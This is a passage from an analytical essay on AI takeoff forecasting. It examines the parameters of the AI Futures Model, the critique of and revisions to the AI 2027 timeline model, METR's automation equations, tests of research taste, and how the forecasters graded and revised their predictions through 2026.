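Halving a team's compute would reveal almost nothing about σ, because output falls by about 30% whatever σ is. A hundredfold cut leaves between 3% and 35% of output, depending on σ. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier method, which is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This has the same problem, because under these assumptions doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 1.4x to 1.5x in every row. Managers would have to estimate the effect of a tenfold or hundredfold change, which few of them have experienced.

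Cunningham and colleagues would prefer to randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get. They acknowledge that this is expensive and suggest using AI agents instead of people. Agents are arguably the better subjects, since the question is how well AI systems would do research with scarce compute. In September 2026, they still listed results from these experiments among the data they hoped companies would provide.

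Researchers would also have to check whether the discoveries work at full scale. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. A team with little compute could therefore find many improvements that work in small models but none that matter at the frontier.

### How fast AI's research taste improves

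The AI Futures Project sets this parameter with two numbers: the slope of AI's improvement in taste as effective compute grows, and the ratio of the best researchers' taste to the median researcher's. In 2025 the forecasters based the slope on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. By August 2026 they had seen results from a forthcoming P-Zero Research evaluation that tests taste directly, on tasks with checkable answers. According to Halstead, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on those tasks in the preliminary results.

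Lifland raised his slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his ratio from 3.7 to 4. Halstead, who also drew on the evaluation, chose a slope of 2.69 and a ratio of 4.35. Kokotajlo kept his slope of 3 and ratio of 4.

These small changes matter because the median run was close to the threshold. Suppose that Lifland's December settings used the older values, and that each step up the human range multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor. The strength of the taste loop is then proportional to the slope times the logarithm of the ratio. Under Lifland's new values, each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last, compared with 20% before. Under Halstead's values it takes 8% less time, and under Kokotajlo's 11% less, if everything else stays at Lifland's December settings. The three forecasters' medians therefore fall on both sides of the threshold.

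The results of a second test are much less impressive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research and compared their answers with experts' labels for 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to chance and a third scored below it.

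The results of the two tests may both be correct. P-Zero's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and companies can train AI on such tasks. TASTE measures agreement with experts on proposals whose value may stay unclear for years. An AI that is excellent at P-Zero's kind of task could speed up work on training efficiency while adding little to the search for new research directions. The AI Futures Model has a single taste parameter, so a user has to decide which kind of taste limits progress before copying a slope from either test.

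With 92 pairs, TASTE is also too small to measure how fast the gap between AI and humans is closing, though the gap itself is large enough to be fairly convincing. The standard error of a score is about 5 percentage points, so 60% is less than two standard errors above guessing. Distinguishing a model that scores 60% from one that scores 65% would take about 750 pairs.

The earliest measurement that could change the estimate of the slope is a larger test of both kinds, given to several generations of AI and to researchers of varying skill. Most of the older models still exist, so an evaluator could estimate the slope without waiting for new ones. Scores from a single model show only its current level, which affects how long the stage after the Automated Coder lasts but not whether progress then accelerates.

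### Was Kokotajlo right to expect little evidence?

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't expect much empirical evidence about takeoff speeds to emerge over the following year, most of which has now passed. He also thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about parameter values.

| Parameter | Competing values | Earliest measurement that could change them | Progress so far |
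|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort | r of 0.8 to 3.5, depending on the field | Software gains while research compute is flat | Frontier compute is still growing |
| Substitution of labour for compute | σ of 2.58 or about zero | A hundredfold cut in researchers' compute | Cunningham and colleagues have asked companies for such experiments |
| Improvement in research taste | Slopes of 2.3, 2.69 and 3 | Taste tests on several generations of AI, with human baselines | P-Zero has preliminary results; researchers have run TASTE twice |

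His first prediction has held up fairly well. Of the three parameters, only taste has new direct tests, and their results conflict. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled concerns research that people still direct, so it bears mainly on the period before full automation. But weak evidence can matter near a threshold. P-Zero's preliminary results, for example, changed Lifland's median.

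He was only partly right about structure. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same data by changing what counts as an input, and a better estimate of r could not have compensated for that. In Tadepalli's model, however, structure matters less than measurement. Adding the capability condition to the efficiency condition lowers the share of explosive simulations from 56% to 49%, whereas moving from the slowest to the fastest fifth of efficiency growth raises the share from 0% to 85%.

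Experiments could also inform some disputes about how to structure the models. One such dispute is whether researchers need frontier-sized experiments. A company could begin to answer this by giving AI agents a hundredth of the usual compute and testing their discoveries on a large model. The results would also inform the estimate of σ, and the company wouldn't have to wait for chip supply to stop growing.

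## Testing the result against other modelling choices and the record

A modelling choice can change both a model's forecast date and which observable first separates it from rival models, and one effect can be large while the other is tiny. For example, METR reports that the AI Futures Model's parameter for how much easier each doubling of time horizon is than the last could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Yet in the earlier time-horizon run, a constant pace and one that needed 10% less time per doubling gave results only a factor of 1.3 apart after a year. Two people can therefore expect dates many years apart and still predict nearly the same measurements for next year.

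### Three kinds of sensitivity test

A one-at-a-time test, like the one behind Epoch AI's ranking of the parameters in Davidson's model, sets each parameter in turn to a low value and then a high one. Testing eight parameters takes only 17 runs, including the baseline, but doesn't show how the parameters interact.

A global test runs the model many times, drawing every parameter at random for each run, and estimates how much of the variation in the output each parameter explains. Tadepalli used a test of this kind to find that efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion.

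METR tested its simple model by moving one parameter through its range while drawing the others at random. Of the eight parameters, only the diminishing-returns exponent β and the automation velocity v had much effect on the median year in which AI can do 99% of research tasks. Slow automation alone pushes that year into 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, which means that raising the automation share from 50% to 73% takes a 37-fold gain. With β at 0.9, the forecast is still 2034. Dates after 2036 require both slow automation and steep diminishing returns, a combination that would be missed by a test that varied one parameter and held the others fixed.

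This ranking applies only to the date. Labour's weight in research hardly changes the date, because labour and compute are both growing fast. But in the two invented settings that reproduced the same past, it determined whether progress exploded or fizzled once compute stopped growing. The starting automation share also has little effect on the date, yet it determines whether a labour speedup of 4x next year points to fast automation. To find out which observable to watch, a modeller therefore has to repeat the test with the separation date as the output.

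A structural test changes the equations themselves. It matters most here because the other two tests explore only the values an equation allows, so they can't reveal a missing bottleneck or a badly chosen curve. The history of the *AI 2027* model contains examples of both.

### The critique of the *AI 2027* model

In June 2025, titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, published a long critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. The model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones add up to a finite total:

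4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon then becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of its starting value or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. One reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, with a median of 2035. Trying absurd inputs like this is an easy way to test a model's structure. If the output barely responds to an input that should matter, the shape of the curve is producing the answer.

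The model also had no uncertainty range for the 10%, although this was one of its most influential numbers. A global test over the published ranges would therefore have missed that influence.

titotal then ran the model backwards. It fitted past time horizons poorly, and it implied an implausible history of how much AI had helped with research. The forecasters traced most of this to a bug in how the code filled in the research speedup between today's AI and a superhuman coder. A comparison with an observable had exposed the bug, whereas a forecast date of 2027 looked no stranger with it than without it.

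The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing the problems they found moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Direct fixes to the mistakes titotal identified account for nine months of that 27-month shift.

The forecasters rejected most of the other criticisms and defended the accelerating curve, which they now think deserved more than its 45% weight. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length must have an infinite horizon, and they also expect long tasks to have more skills in common than short ones do. titotal doubts that later doublings are easier for language models, because the models have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from.

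The argument from infinite horizons is sound, but it shows only that the curve bends upwards somewhere. It doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure, and titotal's objection still holds on that point.

### Where five years went

With median parameter values and accelerating time horizons, the old *AI 2027* model put a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the AI Futures Model put it in December 2031. The forecasters divided the five years as follows:

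| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | About 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizon | About 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Compute for experiments becomes an input to research | About 1 year |

The result in the first row has two causes. The old model left out diminishing returns, so a 2x research speedup would have doubled the growth rate of software efficiency forever. It also assumed larger speedups from AI in the years before a superhuman coder, and the bug caused about half of the difference in speedups.

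Only about 0.6 of the five years came from a measurement, which showed that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the forecasters expected. Roughly three years came from changes to the equations or the code. Random sampling from the old model could not have found these changes, because that model had neither diminishing returns nor a limit on experiments.

The total gap depends on which curve the old model extrapolates. If it extrapolates an ordinary exponential, its forecast for a superhuman coder is September 2028, and the gap shrinks to three and a quarter years.

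### Changing the equations behind labour speedup

In the runs of METR's equations, labour speedup separated fast automation (1/v = 1.5) from slow automation (1/v = 4.2) after eight months, assuming a survey is accurate to within a factor of 1.5. The table repeats the comparison with four other structures. Every version starts from a labour speedup of 1.6x, and v is adjusted so that the speedup initially grows at the same rate as in the original. Without that adjustment, differences in the results could come from different initial growth rates rather than from the structures.

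| Structure | Labour speedup after 1 year, fast and slow | Separation date | AI can do 99% of research tasks, fast setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's equations | 4.2x and 2.1x | 8 months | About 3 years |
| Automation share can't exceed 80% | 3.2x and 2.0x | 10 months | Never |
| Automation share rises in a straight line with log effective compute, as in *GATE* | 4.3x and 2.0x | 8 months | About 1.5 years |
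| Automated tasks can partly replace the rest (ρ = −2) | 4.6x and 2.1x | 8 months | About 3.5 years |
| Labour and compute are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5) | 4.2x and 2.1x | 8 months | About 3 years |

The date of 99% automation ranges from 18 months to never, while the separation date varies by only two months. Labour speedup also separates the two settings sooner than software growth, which takes more than two years to do so in every row.

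How labour and compute combine makes so little difference because in the slow run they grow at almost the same rate, so neither becomes scarce. In the fast run, labour grows faster than compute, but mostly in the second year. By the end of that year, software is growing 4.4-fold a year if the two are poor substitutes, compared with 5.3-fold in the original.

The cap matters more than the table shows, because the gap between the two runs narrows again as both approach the maximum labour speedup of 5x. The gap peaks at about 1.8-fold after 21 months and falls to about 1.5-fold after three years. A survey accurate only to within a factor of 2 could tell the rivals apart after 12 months under the original equations, but never under the capped ones. Anyone who thinks a cap is plausible should therefore measure labour speedup early and precisely, because waiting won't make the answer clearer.

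The cap also removes labour speedup as a backup test for the dispute about diminishing returns. Labour speedup separated β = 0.3 from β = 1.0 after 20 months in the original model, but with the cap the two runs still differ by a factor of less than 1.3 after two years. Software growth separates them after about 12 months with or without the cap.

In all five structures, AI takes over a larger share of research as it improves, and these results depend on that. If new human tasks appeared as fast as AI automated the old ones, as in the strongest version of the expanding pie, labour speedup would stay flat in both runs and could not be used to tell them apart.

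### When models agree because they share assumptions

Several models now give similar dates. Davidson's model, recalibrated to newer data, puts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, *GATE* with median settings gives 2034, and METR's median for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. Kwa, who has tried variations of the AI Futures Model, thinks any reasonable timeline model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

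This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four models are closer to variations on one model than to four independent estimates. They all multiply compute by software efficiency and use similar equations for diminishing returns. They also use numbers taken from each other. METR describes its parameter values as educated guesses taken from other timeline models and from asking around.

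Climate scientists have faced a similar problem in looking for a quantity they can measure today that predicts, across many climate models, how much the planet will eventually warm. In 2014, Peter Caldwell and colleagues automated the search in one large collection of models. They tested 41,741 relationships and concluded that chance could explain all of them. Ordinary significance tests had been misleading because they treated the models as independent. In 2019, Alex Hall and colleagues argued that such a relationship needs a mechanism that researchers can check, and should also hold in models not used to find it.

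A modeller who tests 20 independent observables, all unrelated to takeoff speed, at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to predict it. Running thousands of draws from one model doesn't help, because every draw uses the same equations.

The AI Futures Model's link between an early superhuman coder and a fast takeoff deserves suspicion because part of it comes from the forecasters' assumption that coding and research taste improve together. The rest arises because some parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. Running the model again without the assumption would show how much of the link remains.

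### Grading *AI 2027*

A model can pass all of these tests and still be wrong about the world. *AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions to compare with events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that events are on schedule. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026, raised it to about 75% in a preliminary July update, and gave a range of roughly 70% to 90% in August.

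The overall figure depends heavily on how the graders average. In February, averaging over categories of predictions gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The separate results are more informative:

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
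| 80% time horizon | Pace of 1x | 1.04x against a typical run of the model, 0.66x against the published graph |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speedup of AI software research | Pace of 1x | Well behind |

The time horizon forecast has two grades because the published graph contained an error. Measured progress is either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which curve counts as the prediction. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the numbers behind a graph with the forecast.

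The poor grade for research speedup is even harder to interpret. By the forecasters' own scoring, the speedup had reached only about 17% of what they predicted. The AI Futures Project says *AI 2027* overestimated the speedup in early 2025 because it was published before METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down. The forecasters now think the speedup in late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of that year.

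The choice of starting point can greatly change the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scenario had the speedup rising from 1.10x to 1.20x, and the forecasters now think it rose from 1.02x to 1.11x. The speedup has then made 10% of the predicted rise if measured from the original starting point, but 90% if measured from the corrected one.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own forecast. They chose the metrics and the weights, and in August they dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where they had done badly. Part of the improvement since February may come from that change. But they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, and their first grade was harsher than at least one outsider's. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, put reality only about a month behind the scenario.

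Other forecasters were less accurate, and mostly erred in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, expecting within six months what took six to 18. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were too low.

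Naam judges *AI 2027* much less favourably. At 80% success, the scenario's time horizons are 111 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its internal work and 114 times as long as Google's. Most of that gap comes from the type of task, because METR-style horizons are themselves 33 and 41 times as long as the company figures. The remaining gap is a factor of about 3, or between five and six months at the current doubling time, so Naam's figures don't show that the scenario overestimated METR-style horizons a hundredfold.

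### Which observable would have separated the 2025 rivals?

SWE-bench Verified gave the earliest clear miss for *AI 2027*, about four months after it came out, but the benchmark would have been a poor diagnostic because other forecasters were also too optimistic about it. Respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. The result therefore did little to favour either forecast over the other.

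Revenue was a better test of the forecasts. *AI 2027* slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, while Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the survey's respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Companies know their revenue to within a few per cent, so a twofold gap is easy to detect. By the end of 2025, revenue had distinguished people who expected *AI 2027*'s pace of commercial growth from those who expected about half as much revenue, but it provided little evidence about whether AI would speed up its own development.

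Time horizon measurements settled a different argument even sooner, about whether larger training runs and more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had considered this plausible, with a horizon of perhaps eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, shorter by a factor of 3.5. The gap is 2.6 standard deviations even if the error is as large as the one for Claude Mythos Preview. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, so progress had sped up, but without the very large jump that Greenblatt had considered plausible.

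The best observable for the dispute about takeoff would have been the research speedup itself, measured the same way every few months, but nobody had such a series. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he would most like to extrapolate from regular, high-quality studies of coding speedup. To grade the speedup, the forecasters compared one of their own estimates with another, which is why a new measurement could later change the grade so much.

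### The dates the forecasters revised in 2026

| Month | Forecast | What moved it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizon, and the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August | Slightly earlier | New methods based on coding speedup and revenue |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027, according to all the forecasters | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

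In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time for time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and that Lifland had shortened his to 4.5. Both changes followed METR's revised measurements and its results for three new models. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

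The first change rests on measurements and the second is a judgment. A rough calculation shows their relative size. With the two-hour starting horizon from the earlier example and constant doublings, the lower requirement saves 6 to 9 months and the faster doubling saves 15 to 17. The exact split depends on which change comes first, because a shorter doubling time makes each doubling that the lower requirement removes worth less. (The total is more than the actual shift, since the full model isn't a plain exponential.)

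The November revision was much larger. Kokotajlo had the earliest dates of the three forecasters, and in August he gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. METR then reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7x speedup in progress from AI, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The speedup had the worst grade of any quantity in February, although that grade and the new estimate came from different kinds of evidence.

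Even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. When the forecasters keep only the runs that match that speedup, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. If the runs must also match a 1.2x speedup in May, the forecast moves later, because this rules out many of the runs with the fastest-growing speedups.

Filtering assumes that the equations are right and only the parameters were wrong. A result so unlikely under the model should also raise doubts about the equations. Suppose the forecasters had thought there was a 10% chance that the equations were badly wrong, and a 30% chance of a 1.7x speedup if they were. After seeing the speedup, they should raise the 10% to at least 45%. Lifland and colleagues consider structural explanations, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reach no strong conclusion. February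 2027 therefore deserves less weight than a median from a model under which the observation was likely.

Part of METR's result may come from extra compute for experiments, as Tadepalli suggests. Under Greenblatt's formula, twice the trend level of this compute would speed up progress by 1.24x with no extra help from AI, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute.

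Tadepalli also questions the labour speedups that would explain METR's result. If the speedup were 7x, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, to losing its frontier AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. According to Tadepalli, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of compute to keep frontier AI rather than return to GPT-5.2. Both answers imply a speedup of only about 1.3x.

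The 1.3x figure excludes whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, so the full labour speedup must be higher, as Tadepalli accepts. But METR's baseline also includes some help from AI, so the comparison is fairer than it looks. The bigger weakness is that the answers come from a different company. Asking Anthropic's staff the same question would give direct evidence on whether AI caused the acceleration.

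Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the November revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks many people should have updated months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. That criticism is partly fair because the companies' statements supported the same conclusion, but outsiders had good reason to discount them until METR had examined the internal data at one of the companies.
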